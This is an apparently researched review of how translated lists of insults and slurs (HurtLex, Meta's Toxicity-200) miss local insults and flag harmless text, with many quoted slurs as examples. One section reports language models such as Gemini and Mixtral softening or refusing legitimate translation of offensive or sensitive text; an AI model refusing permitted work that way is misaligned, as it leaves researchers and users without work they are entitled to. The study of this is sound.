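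Osenova leaves out several words, including the Bulgarian for "entrepreneur", "porter", "special correspondent", "plant biotechnologies" and "normal". All of them are correct Bulgarian, so a spell-checker would not flag them. Other words were harder to decide on. "Smart" is a compliment unless it is said sarcastically, and "professor" can mock a person who claims to know about everything.

The project also found gaps in the kind of resource that HurtLex depends on. Translation by sense works only if the resource records the insulting sense in both languages. Osenova linked the entries to a Bulgarian wordnet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning, as BabelNet does. For 729 of the 1,370 entries, the wordnet lacked either the word or the relevant sense. It listed "swine" only as a farm animal, and "worm" only as an animal and a computer virus.

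*Measuring Gender Bias in West Slavic Language Models* (Martinková, Stańczak and Augenstein, 2023) used HurtLex to count hurtful words in sentences that language models had completed. Because the results depended on the list, a native speaker checked the Czech version and identified 2,231 of its 3,015 entries (74%) as correct Czech words. An appendix gives the total as 3,046, which lowers the share to 73%.

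The speaker answered a much easier question than the Greek annotators, because any real Czech word counted, including slang, regional words and inflected forms, whether or not it was offensive. The Czech word for "entrepreneur" would have passed. The 74% is therefore an upper limit on the share of useful entries, and the true share could be far lower.

For Polish and Slovak, Martinková and colleagues had no such check and looked up HurtLex's entries automatically in a wordnet. It contained 41% of the Polish entries and 29% of the Slovak ones, or 47% and 36% after software had reduced the words to their dictionary forms. These figures understate how many entries are real words, because a wordnet leaves out many words, especially slang. The researchers ran the same test on a lexicon of nearly 20,000 words that rates general vocabulary for emotion, and the wordnet contained only 55% of its Polish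 entries and 41% of its Slovak ones. HurtLex's lower percentages could be due to bad translation, but also to wordnets covering insults less fully than ordinary words.

### Why the three results differ so much

The headline figures make the Czech list look three times as good as the Greek one. They answer different questions, as the table shows.

| Version | Share of original entries | What the figure counts |
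|---|---|---|
| Greek | 737 of 3,114 (24%) | Words that four annotators all judged offensive, with repeated forms removed |
| Bulgarian | 817 of 2,865 (29%) | Entries that a linguist had so far marked as clearly offensive, with repeated forms merged |
| Czech | 2,231 of 3,015 (74%) | Real Czech words, offensive or not, with repeated forms included |

The Bulgarian share also depends on which total is used. It rises to 60% if calculated from the 1,370 entries left after the first cut. That figure would be fairer if the first cut removed only duplicates, but it probably removed some errors too.

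Removing only the five kinds of translation error from the Greek list makes it easier to compare with the Czech one. About 2,430 of the 3,114 Greek entries remain, including harmless words, archaic words and repeated forms. That is 78%, close to the Czech 74%, so roughly a quarter of the entries in both languages were not proper words or phrases. The Greek check also excluded entries that were not insults, which removed most of the rest, but the Czech check did not include this step.

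All three languages have good dictionaries and a fair amount of text online. HurtLex also covers languages that have much less of both, and its translations into those languages may well be worse.

### How translation software mishandles offensive vocabulary

The errors in a finished list are visible, but it is seldom possible to tell what caused them. Costa-jussà and colleagues looked for causes in their study of added toxicity. They tested harmless English sentences, whereas someone who translates a toxic word list starts with insults, listed without context. The study is still useful here because it shows translation software confusing offensive and ordinary words.

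The sentences came from HolisticBias, a collection of sentences built from templates, such as "I am a disabled parent." Each combines a noun with one of nearly 600 descriptions of people, covering traits such as age, body type and sexual orientation. None of the English sentences contains an entry from Meta's English list. NLLB, Meta's translation model, translated them into 164 languages. In about three quarters of the translations that contained a word from the list for their language, the toxic word corresponded to the description of the person.

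The researchers distinguish two ways this can happen. In a mistranslation, the toxic word replaces a harmless word in the source. For example, the model translated "gangly" in "Hi! I'm a gangly child" as the Catalan word *malparit*, which means "bastard". In a hallucination, the toxic word has no counterpart in the source. For "I love being chubby", the model produced a French sentence containing *grosse chatte*. *Grosse* is a fair translation of "chubby", but nothing in the source corresponds to *chatte*, a vulgar word for the female genitals that also means a female cat.

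Nonsense words in HolisticBias, such as "blicket" and "coodle", had the highest rate of toxic translations, at 3.0%, compared with 1.5% for terms about sexual orientation. The model sometimes translated these made-up words as insults. The larger of two versions of the model had particular trouble with "doff", possibly because it resembles *dof*, South African slang for "stupid". Rare slang is not very different from nonsense words to translation software, so the software is likely to guess wildly at slang too.

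The translations were also inconsistent. Each description appears in about 780 sentences, and "queer" received a toxic translation in 374 of them in Kinyarwanda, 218 in French, 201 in Basque and 24 in Catalan. The model could evidently produce either an insult or a neutral word, depending on the rest of the sentence. When a developer translates a word on its own and saves the first result, chance partly determines which of the two ends up on the list.

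#### What the source-contribution measure shows

The researchers used a method called ALTI+ to separate mistranslation from hallucination. A translation model writes one word at a time, basing each word on the source sentence and the words it has already written. ALTI+ estimates how much each of these contributes, and the source sentence's share is called the source contribution. A low source contribution means the model was mostly continuing its own text, which is a warning sign of hallucination. The researchers set the threshold at 40%.

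Among toxic words that corresponded to a description, 45.6% had a source contribution above that threshold. The researchers conclude that a good part of added toxicity comes from mistranslation, and some of the rest from hallucination. The claim about mistranslation is reasonable, but the one about hallucination is weaker than it sounds, because only 54.8% of harmless words were above the threshold. By the same standard, 45% of harmless words would be suspected hallucinations, compared with 54% of toxic ones. The threshold is close to the average source contribution, which was 40.1% for toxic words and 40.7% for harmless ones.

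The paper also reports a statistically significant difference in typical source contribution between toxic and harmless translations in 84% of the languages, but with so many sentences, even a tiny difference can be significant. When the researchers tested the link directly, they found that low source contribution was more common among toxic translations in 59% of languages. They write in an appendix that low source contribution "may play some small role". Comparing whole languages, they found no significant relation between average source contribution and the amount of toxicity.

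Source contribution was a little more informative when combined with instability, which the researchers measured by checking whether the model translated a description the same way beside each of 30 nouns. Where the translation kept changing and the source contribution was low, 0.60% of translations used a toxic word for the description, twice the overall rate of 0.30%. The researchers present this as a rough clue to the causes, not as a way to detect toxicity.

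Better evidence about causes comes from a small experiment in the same paper. The researchers trained new models to translate from English into eight languages. For one set of models, they first removed every sentence pair in which one side had more listed toxic words than the other. Matches with the lists in the models' output fell from 2,320 to 247 in Spanish, from 1,167 to 129 in Basque and from 3,697 to 70 in Kinyarwanda, while translation quality hardly changed. This suggests that the models had learned many of their toxic mistranslations from bad sentence pairs. The researchers used the same lists to clean the data and to count the matches, so the experiment can't show what happened to insults that were not listed.

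### Newer translation systems and language models

Recent tests have mostly used sentences or asked a model to explain an insult instead of translating it. They are better evidence of how newer systems treat offensive words than of the quality of a list made with those systems.

*Omnilingual MT* repeated the search for added toxicity with newer systems. It scored each source sentence and its translation with its own classifier, OmniTOX, and looked for increases, after correcting for the classifier's tendency to score some languages higher than others. It concludes that all the systems reliably preserved the toxicity of the source. Language models added slightly more toxicity when translating out of English, and conventional translation models added slightly more when translating into it. An older NLLB model, about the size of the one Costa-jussà and colleagues had tested, also did well, so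 the good result may owe as much to the different sentences and measure as to progress in translation.

General-purpose language models tend to tone down offensive language or refuse to translate it, which older translation systems mostly don't do. *Lost – or Filtered – in Translation* (2026), a conference talk, compared how Google Translate and Google's language model Gemini translated English film subtitles containing slurs and hate speech into Italian. Google Translate did not soften the offensive language. Early versions of Gemini deflected or neutralised it, and the latest versions refused the task. The published summary gives no counts, and the speaker used a plain request with no instructions about tone.

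*Human, ChatGPT and DeepSeek Translation of Arabic Taboo Expressions* reports similar errors. It compares the published English translation of *Woman at Point Zero*, a novel by the Egyptian writer Nawal El Saadawi, with the output of two language models. Both models wrote fluent English but tended to weaken or misread the taboo expressions. The study is small, covering one novel and either 20 expressions, according to its abstract, or 50, according to its main text.

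A model may refuse to translate a sentence even if it contains no swearwords. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025) cites a Gujarati sentence reporting that a politician had accused members of a rival party of rape. The model Mixtral answered with an apology instead of a translation. If a script saved such an answer as a list entry, the list would contain a polite English sentence in place of the insult.

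Training a model specifically for translation can prevent most of these refusals. Bell and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, on translation examples, and it then refused less often in all 17 languages tested. Human annotators checked a sample of texts that the original model seemed to have refused and found that the retrained model had translated all of them. The software for detecting refusals was unreliable in some languages, such as Levantine Arabic, where only 40% of the refusals it reported were real. A model that no longer refuses may still translate badly. In some languages with little training text, a toxicity classifier did worse on the retrained model's translations.

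To translate an insult well, a model must understand it as well as be willing to translate it. Habib, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, asked five language models to explain 53 Bangla insults and their closest English counterparts, one at a time. Human reviewers judged 89% of the Bangla explanations correct, compared with 97% of the English ones. That is a good result for words shown without a sentence around them, and much better than older word-by-word translations would suggest. The models were mostly small and cheap, so the strongest current models may do better. But translating an insult is harder than explaining it, because a translator must also find an equally strong word in the other language.

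Researchers now try to prevent softening through the instructions they give models. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), a study of hate speech detection in Urdu, tells the models to preserve the intensity of each post and not to "soften or sanitise" it. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) adds chosen examples to the request, and involves people in the process, to keep harmful expressions intact when a model translates Singapore's colloquial English. The paper reports that it was still hard to detect implied or context-dependent toxicity that translation may lose.

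Such instructions can also make a translation more vulgar than the original. The request in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* is for natural Polish equivalents of English slang and profanity, and it includes one example translation. The English tweet in that example contains no swearword and ends with "smh" ("shaking my head"), but the Polish version ends with *kurwa*, one of the strongest swearwords in Polish.

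## Which slurs and insults does a translated list miss?

Even a perfectly translated list misses insults that have no counterpart on the original list. A translator can render the English "motherfucker" as the Hindi *madarchod*, which means the same, but nothing on the English list would prompt them to add *behenchod* ("sister-fucker"), another very common Hindi insult. For this reason, Meta let the translators of Toxicity-200 add local insults.

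### Insults without an English original

Some insults make sense only to people who know a country's history. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin et al., 2025) presents tweets in 15 African languages that native speakers labelled as hateful, abusive or neutral. One tweet in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, calls a woman *nafxanyaa*. The word comes from the Amharic for "rifle-bearer" and once meant the soldiers who settled in southern Ethiopia after the empire conquered it in the late nineteenth century. Today it is a hostile name for Amhara people. The English translation printed beside the tweet renders the word as "naughty girl", which loses the ethnic insult.

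A Zulu tweet in the same collection contains *amakwerekwere*, a contemptuous South African word for immigrants from other African countries. The printed translation is "foreigner". English has no closer word, so no entry in an English seed list would lead a translator to *amakwerekwere*.

English lists also lack insults based on caste. For example, people of other castes use *Chamar*, the name of a Dalit caste in northern India, as a term of abuse. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) describes a slur list that the Indian civic technology organisation Tattle built without translating an existing list. Eight to ten contributors met online for an hour a week to add and discuss entries. Many belonged to marginalised communities or worked closely with them. The list had more than 650 entries in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English, with notes on how severe each one is and whether people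 also use it casually. Its categories include caste, class, religion and political affiliation.

Insults about a person's family often consist of ordinary words. *Developing a Multilingual Annotated Corpus of Misogyny and Aggression* (2020) quotes a Hindi post that calls a man "a worm born out of your sister" and warns him not to mistake the writer for "your mother's boyfriend". The Hindi text also tells him to go elsewhere for his sister's *halala*, a practice in which a divorced Muslim woman marries and divorces another man before remarrying her first husband. The taunt insults both his religion and his family, and no English swearword corresponds to it.

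Other insults come from the names of local identities. *Evaluation of large language models using an Indian language LGBTI+ lexicon* (2023) explains that many transgender people in India call themselves *hijra*, while others use the word to demean men they consider effeminate. English has no equivalent term, so a translator working from an English list would have to think of *hijra* unprompted.

### Insults of several words

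The most common insult in *Detection and Analysis of Offensive Online Content in Hausa Language* is *dan iska*, whose parts the paper translates as "son of" and "air". Together they mean something like "rascal". Neither word is offensive alone, so a filter needs the whole phrase as an entry.

The Serbian phrase *zapržiti nekome čorbu*, "to spice up someone's stew", means to make trouble for someone deliberately. Linguists call such phrases multiword expressions. Stanković, Jokić and colleagues (2020) give this example in *Multi-word Expressions for Abusive Speech Detection in Serbian*. They set out to add expressions like it to the Serbian version of HurtLex, but first they had to remove 803 of its 2,518 entries (32%) because these were not Serbian words or phrases. Another 658 entries were in the wrong form.

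This cleaning and the removal of duplicates left 265 multiword entries, and the researchers rejected 109 of them. Many were literal translations that Serbian speakers wouldn't use. For example, "snake in the grass" had become *zmija u travi*, but a Serbian speaker would just say *zmija*, "snake".

To find expressions that Serbian speakers do use, the researchers assembled 2,851 "trigger words", single words likely to occur in abusive phrases. They then searched dictionaries, a collection of threats and the web for expressions containing at least one of them. This produced 4,624 candidates, which they sorted by hand:

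| Judgement | Expressions |
|---|---|
| Abusive | 1,260 |
| Possibly abusive | 462 |
| Not abusive | 2,902 |

The trigger word alone did not reliably show whether an expression was abusive. *Junak* means "hero", and *junak romana* is the hero of a novel, but *junak na jeziku*, "hero on the tongue", mocks someone who is brave only in words. For 45% of the trigger words, the search found no abusive expressions. The method also tends to miss insults that contain no word from the trigger list.

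Counting variants separately, the researchers found 1,832 abusive or possibly abusive expressions, about a quarter of which had four or more words. Exact matching is more likely to fail on long phrases. For example, a list containing *glup kao klada* ("stupid as a log") would miss *glup je kao klada*, which adds the verb "is". Exact matching also fails when word endings change. *Ženski petko*, an insult for a man whom the speaker considers unmanly, becomes *ženskog petka* in the genitive case.

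The researchers generated the inflected forms automatically from a Serbian dictionary. Matching expressions that have other words inserted in them takes more elaborate rules, and they had written these for only 68 verbal expressions when they published. In a trial on about 8,000 tweets, their single words and expressions together produced around 800 matches, of which 80–90% indicated abuse. They call this result preliminary, and the figure may have been raised by their use of a Twitter collection, probably the same one, when sorting the expressions. They don't report recall, so it's unclear how much abuse the extended list still missed.

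### Dialects, mixed languages and new words

A list for "Spanish" or "English" usually reflects one or two varieties of the language. The error analysis in *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), which describes a system for rewriting toxic sentences, includes the South American expression *vale pico* ("worthless"). The paper places it mainly in Argentina, though it is better known as Chilean slang. In Chile, *pico* is a vulgar word for the penis, but in Spain it normally means a beak or a mountain peak, so a translator from Madrid might never think of the expression.

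English has the same problem. A list from the United States would probably omit two terms in the labelling instructions for *LionGuard 2* (2025), a content moderation system for Singapore. "Sarong party girl" is a derogatory name for an Asian woman who pursues white men for ulterior motives, and "indon" is a shortened word for Indonesians that can be an ethnic slur.

A word can also be an insult in only one part of a country. Muhammad and colleagues report that *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. A translator working from an English list of insults would not come up with it.

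People who speak several languages mix them in one sentence, so a filter that uses one list per language can miss insults. The *LionGuard 2* instructions include the mostly English phrase "wah knn - today so hot", in which "knn" abbreviates a Hokkien Chinese curse about the listener's mother. In Nigeria, people writing in English use *ashawo*, a word for a prostitute. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) lists it among culture-specific terms that a toxicity classifier recognised with varying success. The activists who contributed to *The Uli Dataset* (2023), a collection of tweets for research on online abuse of women, suggested treating Indian English as a separate language, partly because its speakers mix in words from other Indian languages.

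Many Indians also type Hindi in Latin letters, with no fixed spelling. A comment in *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021) begins *Abe kutte*, roughly "hey, dog". A Hindi list in the Devanagari script would miss this spelling. A Latin-letter list might miss it too if it had only the dictionary form, *kutta*, because the ending changes when the word is used to address someone. The paper respells some Devanagari comments in Latin letters for its readers, so this comment may originally have been in Devanagari. Still, the problem is common enough that TextDetox keeps a separate list for Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

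Speakers coin new insults faster than anyone can update a list. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, gives the example "fulanimal", which joins "animal" to the name of the Fulani, a West African people. A filter that matches only whole words will not find "Fulani" or "animal" inside it.

Unlisted inflections are easier to fix than the other gaps, since software can often predict them. *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) matches Russian and Ukrainian words by their stems and uses conjugation rules for French verbs. Costa-jussà and colleagues reported low false-negative rates, but only for unlisted inflections.

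### The RTP-LX test

*RTP-LX*, a Microsoft paper by de Wynter, Watts and colleagues (2024), tests Toxicity-200 more broadly. It compiles about 1,100 toxic prompts in each of 28 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. Each prompt is the opening of a text for a language model to continue.

About 1,000 of the prompts in each language began as English sentences on Reddit. Professional translators adapted them, replacing American references with local ones where they could. For every language except English, the researchers added 50 to 100 local prompts that had to meet three conditions:

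- They could not be explicitly toxic, for example by containing profanity.
- They had to be hard to translate into English.
- They had to concern the local culture and be capable of leading to output that would offend a native speaker.

The paper's example of a sensitive local subject is the Thai monarchy. Even the question "What is the role of a monarch in a country?" could lead to an answer that offends some Thai readers.

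The researchers flagged a prompt if it contained any Toxicity-200 entry. The lists flagged 24.3% of the toxic prompts on average (standard deviation 8.3 points), ranging from 10% in Japanese to 46% in Thai. They flagged almost none of the harmless continuations that the translators had written for comparison.

De Wynter and colleagues report that the lists flagged fewer local prompts than adapted ones, a difference they give as "−8% average". This most likely means eight percentage points, because they call the local rate "much lower" and a relative drop of 8% would be only about two points. If the overall average weights each prompt equally, the lists flagged roughly 25% of the adapted prompts and 17% of the local ones.

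An earlier version of the paper reported very different numbers: 43.4% overall, a range from 12% in Japanese to 57% in Italian, and a gap of 27 points for the local prompts. The results evidently depend heavily on details of the data or the matching, so small differences between languages mean little. The large difference between Thai and Japanese may also be partly technical, since neither language puts spaces between words.

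The lists flagged 24.3% of the adapted prompts, perhaps half of what they could have caught. The researchers chose the Reddit prompts so that about half were explicitly toxic. The other half scored below the toxicity threshold but had toxic continuations. A list that caught every explicit prompt and nothing else would therefore flag about 50% of the adapted prompts.

The lower rate for the local prompts is also partly by design, because the researchers excluded profanity that simple matching could detect. More surprisingly, the lists still flagged about one in six of these prompts. Some matches may come from existing collections of offensive posts, which the researchers added to the Hebrew, Danish, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese sets. Others may be words that are offensive only in some contexts.

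The test can't show why the list missed a prompt. The prompt may contain a local slur that the list lacks, or it may contain no toxic word at all, like the question about the monarch. A better list could catch only the prompts with slurs. To count the missing slurs, native speakers would have to read the unflagged prompts and mark every insulting word.

The test also provides little evidence about dialects, because the Spanish prompts focus on Spain and the French prompts on France. The result for the harmless continuations is weak evidence of precision, because the translators wrote them to be as inoffensive as possible.

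### How large is the gap?

A more direct measure would compare a translated list with one that speakers of the language compiled independently. The TextDetox lists are not fully independent, although El Attar and colleagues describe them as independently constructed. The organisers added Toxicity-200 to the original nine lists, and the Tatar list includes Russian expressions translated into Tatar. Some of the overlap with a translated list would therefore come from copying.

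The *AfriHate* lexicons are better candidates for comparison with Toxicity-200. Muhammad and colleagues asked native speakers for hateful, abusive or controversial words, and social media influencers collected more from their followers through an anonymous form. The researchers also used two existing hate speech lexicons, and native speakers checked the results. The lexicons range from 36 keywords in Swahili to 626 in Kinyarwanda. They are public, so anyone can make the comparison entry by entry.

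*NaijaHate* would allow a similar comparison for Nigeria. It lists 84 ordinary slurs and five combinations like "fulanimal". The ordinary slurs include 28 Yoruba, 12 Hausa, 11 Pidgin and 7 Igbo words, and 26 English words that the researchers consider specific to Nigeria.

The Serbian work gives a rough idea of how much a translated list contributes: only 602 of its 2,851 trigger words (21%) came from HurtLex. The rest came from Serbian dictionaries and from threats and posts. The 21% probably understates HurtLex's share, because the researchers seem to have counted only the HurtLex words they didn't already have. Trigger words also aren't necessarily insults.

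Missing a common insult weakens a filter far more than missing a rare one, but counting entries gives both the same weight. The Hausa study reports how often its most frequent terms occurred. The last column of the table estimates whether a careful translator working from an English list would produce each term.

| Hausa term | Meaning | Share | Likely on a translated list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *dan iska* | Rascal | 27.7% | Perhaps |
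| *kutumar uba* | Obscene insult about the father | 10.4% | Perhaps |
| *shege*, *shegiya* | Bastard | 9.0% | Yes |
| *jaki* | Donkey | 8.7% | Yes |
| *uwarka* | Your mother | 8.0% | No |
| *dan kutumar uba* | Variant of *kutumar uba* | 6.9% | Perhaps |
| *wawa* | Fool | 6.9% | Yes |
| *jahili* | Ignorant person | 6.9% | Yes |
| *ubanka* | Your father | 6.6% | No |

On this estimate, terms with obvious English counterparts make up about 32% of the total, and the two terms that a translator would almost certainly miss make up about 15%. Another 45% depends on whether an English word such as "scoundrel" or "dickhead" reminds the translator of a local phrase. Even mistranslating "ass" as "donkey" would work in Hausa, because *jaki* (donkey) is a common insult.

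Lists and datasets that speakers compile have gaps too. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found hate speech and harassment data originally written in Hausa and in Swahili. For sexual content, it found only translated material in Hausa and only culturally adapted translations in Swahili. Researchers who search the original data for insults that a translated list misses would therefore find ethnic slurs more easily than sexual ones.

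## When does a correctly translated word flag harmless text?

Lists in every language contain context-dependent entries like "prick". Even if a translator chooses the right word for such an entry, the filter will still flag harmless texts, because exact matching ignores meaning. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* identifies this lack of contextual understanding as a weakness of early keyword methods.

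*No Language Left Behind* explains that so many insults are ordinary words because speakers use metaphor and innuendo to get around society's attempts to curb offensive language. They may use the name of an animal or a body part, for instance. Technical terms can be ambiguous too. "Slag" is the waste from smelting metal and also a British insult for a woman.

### Everyday words that double as insults

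The words in the table are all on Meta's Spanish list. Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues found them while checking translations by SeamlessM4T, a Meta system that translates speech and text (*Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, 2023).

| Spanish word | Everyday meaning | Offensive meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *perra* | Female dog | "Bitch" |
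| *zorra* | Vixen | "Slut" |
| *mariquita* | Ladybird | Slur for a gay or effeminate man |
| *capullo* | Flower bud or cocoon | "Dickhead", in Spain |
| *pitos* | Whistles | Penises |
| *pinche* | Kitchen assistant | "Damned", in Mexico |

The English word "slut" has hardly any harmless uses, so an English filter can flag it fairly safely. *Zorra* is a correct translation, but a Spanish filter that contains it will also flag articles about foxes. Meta's notes to its translators can't prevent this, because *zorra* is right for the sense the notes describe and the finished list contains only the word. Sometimes a translation is less ambiguous than the original. *Gilipollas*, a common Spanish translation of "prick", is only ever an insult.

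Adjectives can also be ambiguous. The Portuguese *inútil* ("useless") is an insult when said of a person, but not in "this smartphone is useless", an example from *Contextual-Lexicon Approach for Abusive Language Detection* (2021). The paper uses the MOL lexicon, whose annotators marked *inútil* as context-dependent and *vadia* ("slut") as offensive in any context. Those labels describe Brazilian usage, but in Portugal *vadia* can describe a stray dog (*cadela vadia*).

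Meta's lists also cause false alarms because they include body parts. *Mamas* is the ordinary medical word for breasts in Portuguese, so a filter that contains it would flag advice on breast examinations. The entry makes more sense for Meta's purpose of finding bad translations. SeamlessM4T translated "moms" in "I hate right-wing moms" as *mamas*, and the match exposed the mistake. In another case, a Meta model translated the Kurdish word for a dinosaur's claw as "penis". *No Language Left Behind* acknowledges that the lists match Wikipedia pages about biology and health, and warns against assuming that they are suitable for moderating content.

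Words for groups of people, such as the Indian *hijra*, can also flag harmless text when they serve as both a name and an insult. In their study of added toxicity, Costa-jussà and colleagues found that translations of "gay", "lesbian" and terms ending in "-sexual" matched the lists unusually often. Some of these translations were slurs, but others may have been neutral names for a sexual orientation that contained a listed word. The researchers don't report how many were of each kind.

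Friends also insult each other affectionately. The Spanish list contains *cabrón* ("bastard"), which many men in Spain and Mexico call their friends. *Detection and Analysis of Offensive Online Content in Hausa Language* reports that few posts in one of its collections expressed negative sentiment, and suggests that people had used many of the abusive terms less offensively. This evidence is indirect, since a cheerful post can still contain a real insult.

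Some false alarms occur because two unrelated words have the same spelling. In the SeamlessM4T translations into Catalan, the only false alarm among 232 flagged sentences was "Pet", which matched *pet*, the Catalan word for a fart, after the software converted it to lower case.

In Spanish, 30 of 856 flagged sentences (3.5%) were false alarms. The words responsible included *homo*, *perico* (a parakeet, or slang for cocaine), *vegas* (fertile plains, or the American city) and *orto*. *Vegas* may be a typing error for *vergas*, a vulgar word for penises. Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues say *orto* should never count as toxic. In standard Spanish it means the rising of the sun or a star, but in Argentina it is a vulgar word for the backside, which is probably why someone put it on the list. An Argentine annotator might have judged some of these matches differently.

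Leaving ambiguous words off a list also lets some insults through. The same researchers used Meta's lists to stop SeamlessM4T from adding insults to its translations. The system used *burro* ("donkey") as an insult in 16 of the resulting Spanish sentences, and the filter missed all of them.

### The native-speaker check of Toxicity-200

Costa-jussà and colleagues measured how often Meta's lists raise false alarms in machine translations of the HolisticBias sentences, which contain no listed word in the original English. They collected every translation that matched the list in eight target languages, counting the two forms of written Chinese separately. A native-speaking linguist then decided whether the matched word was toxic in its sentence. The instructions gave "You should feel nothing but a small prick" as an example of a harmless use.

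The last column of the table comes from a separate check of sentences that the lists had not flagged.

| Language | Flagged sentences | False alarms | Share of flagged sentences | Missed variants of listed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 49 | 29 | 59.2% | 0 of 280 |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 427 | 35.8% | 0 of 273 |
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 313 | 5.9% | 0 of 255 |
| Basque | 4,802 | 45 | 0.9% | 7 of 279 |
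| French | 898 | 1 | 0.1% | 8 of 276 |
| Catalan | 158 | 0 | 0% | 0 of 279 |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0 | 0% | 0 of 271 |
| Chinese (traditional) | 0 | 0 | – | 2 of 280 |

The researchers call the percentages in the fourth column "false positive rates". Statisticians normally use that term for the share of all harmless texts that a filter flags, but these figures are shares of the flagged sentences, so they equal 100% minus precision. The two measures rank languages differently. Simplified Chinese has the worst percentage in the column but only 29 false alarms in almost 473,000 translations, or about 0.006%. That rate was slightly higher for the Basque list, which had 45 false alarms, and about ten times as high for the Kinyarwanda list.

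A few bad entries can produce a high percentage because HolisticBias repeats each description in hundreds of sentences. One or two ambiguous words could account for most of the 427 Persian false alarms, but the researchers don't name the entries responsible.

The rules also kept some harmless uses out of the count. The linguists had to accept a match as correct if the word was toxic "regardless of context", and the instructions gave "fucking" as an example, so a translation meaning "I'm fucking proud of you" would have counted as toxic. This probably made little difference to the HolisticBias results, but friendly swearing is common online.

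The check of unflagged sentences does not measure missed abuse, because it covered only unlisted forms of listed words. The researchers drew up to 300 translations per language from the kinds of sentences most likely to produce toxic words. They told the linguists to count only unlisted forms of listed words and ignore any other word, even if they personally found it toxic. A slur would therefore not have counted if no form of it was on the list. In Spanish, *burro* would have counted only if the list already had another form of it.

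*ReSeTOX* (2023), which describes a way to reduce added toxicity, relies on these results to justify part of its case for using Meta's lists. It cites the low false-alarm rates in most of the languages and "no lack of morphological variants". The rates were low on the HolisticBias sentences, but the claim about variants is slightly overstated because the French and Basque lists are missing some forms.

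### Why the same lists do worse on other texts

Costa-jussà and colleagues repeated the check on FLORES-200, a collection of more formal sentences, using the same lists and translation model. The lists flagged only 37 translations across the eight languages, and 32 of them (86%) were false alarms, compared with 5.7% of those flagged on HolisticBias. All nine Persian matches were false, as were 19 of the 23 in Kinyarwanda.

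False alarms made up most of the matches in the formal translations partly because those translations contained very little real toxicity. But false alarms were also more common per sentence. The Kinyarwanda list wrongly flagged nearly 2% of the collection's 1,000 or so Kinyarwanda sentences, compared with 0.07% of the HolisticBias translations. The most likely explanation is that formal prose covers many more subjects, whereas HolisticBias reuses a few sentence templates, so an ambiguous word like "vixen" or "whistles" has little chance to appear in it.

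Barrault, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *SeamlessM4T*, found the same pattern across many more languages. They tested the SeamlessM4T system on HolisticBias and on FLEURS, which consists of recordings of people reading sentences from an earlier version of FLORES-200. They then checked by hand every translation that the lists flagged for added toxicity. In translations out of English, 97–98% of the matches on HolisticBias were toxic. On FLEURS, 80–84% were false alarms, both for SeamlessM4T and for an older combination of systems.

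The overall rates of flagged translations do not show this difference. For speech translated into text, the lists flagged an average of 0.21% of SeamlessM4T's translations of FLEURS and 0.19% of its translations of HolisticBias. The table combines these rates with the results of the manual check. Its counts are approximate because the flagging rates are averages over languages.

| Per 100,000 translations out of English | FLEURS | HolisticBias |
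|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 210 | 190 |
| Really toxic | About 34 | About 185 |
| False alarms | About 176 | About 5 |

The system added about five times as much toxicity to the HolisticBias sentences as to the formal sentences, but someone who saw only the first row would conclude that it added slightly more to the formal ones.

The proportion of matches that are false alarms also depends on the quality of the translation system. When FLEURS was translated into English and checked against the same English list, 57.7% of SeamlessM4T's matches were false alarms, compared with 19.7% for Whisper, a speech system from OpenAI. Whisper produced twice as many matches, so for every 42 real cases of toxicity and 58 false alarms from SeamlessM4T, it produced about 161 real cases and 39 false alarms. Most of the difference in false alarm rates comes from SeamlessM4T's output containing fewer real cases.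 A list can therefore appear to get worse when the translations have improved.

These results also help explain why the French list did so well in the native-speaker check. When Meta's researchers tested it on machine-translated Jigsaw comments, 40% of the comments it flagged were harmless according to the original raters, compared with 0.1% of the flagged HolisticBias sentences. Part of the gap comes from the different instructions. The Jigsaw raters judged whole comments, so they could rate a friendly comment with a swearword as harmless, while the linguists had to accept any word they considered toxic in every context.

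The Jigsaw test also gives some idea of how much ambiguity translation adds. The English list's false-alarm share was 37%, only three points below the French list's, and the average across all the languages with reasonably good translations was 44%. When the researchers counted a match only if the English original also contained a listed word, the average fell to about 30%. This stricter rule cut false alarms from 2.6% to 1.2% of the harmless comments. Some of the false alarms it removed probably came from listed words with a broader everyday meaning than any English insult. The others remained even though both versions contained a listed word, so broad translations can't be the whole explanation. But the test probably understates the problem because it used translated English comments, and posts originally written in French would use the everyday senses of French words more often.

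Meta's researchers no longer rely only on word lists to measure added toxicity. *Omnilingual MT* looks for a rise in the score from the OmniTOX classifier. The researchers set the threshold for this rise so that about 5% of harmless professional translations would exceed it. They also required the classifier to give the translation at least a 20% chance of being toxic, which removes some false alarms from tiny score changes. With both conditions, the classifier flagged no more than 1.1% of any system's translations. The paper reports no manual check of these cases, and many could be false alarms, as with the word lists, because there is so little real toxicity to find.

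### When the software can't tell where a word ends

Chinese has no spaces between words, so a filter that matches whole words needs another way to divide the text. The character 操 can be a vulgar word for sex, but it is also part of 体操, "gymnastics", so a filter that treats every character as a separate word would flag news about gymnastics.

For such languages, Meta's detector uses SentencePiece to split both the list entries and the text into pieces that don't always correspond to words. Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues warn that SentencePiece might split the English word "assigned" so that "ass" becomes a separate piece and triggers a match. That would bring back the Scunthorpe problem, which whole-word matching had solved.

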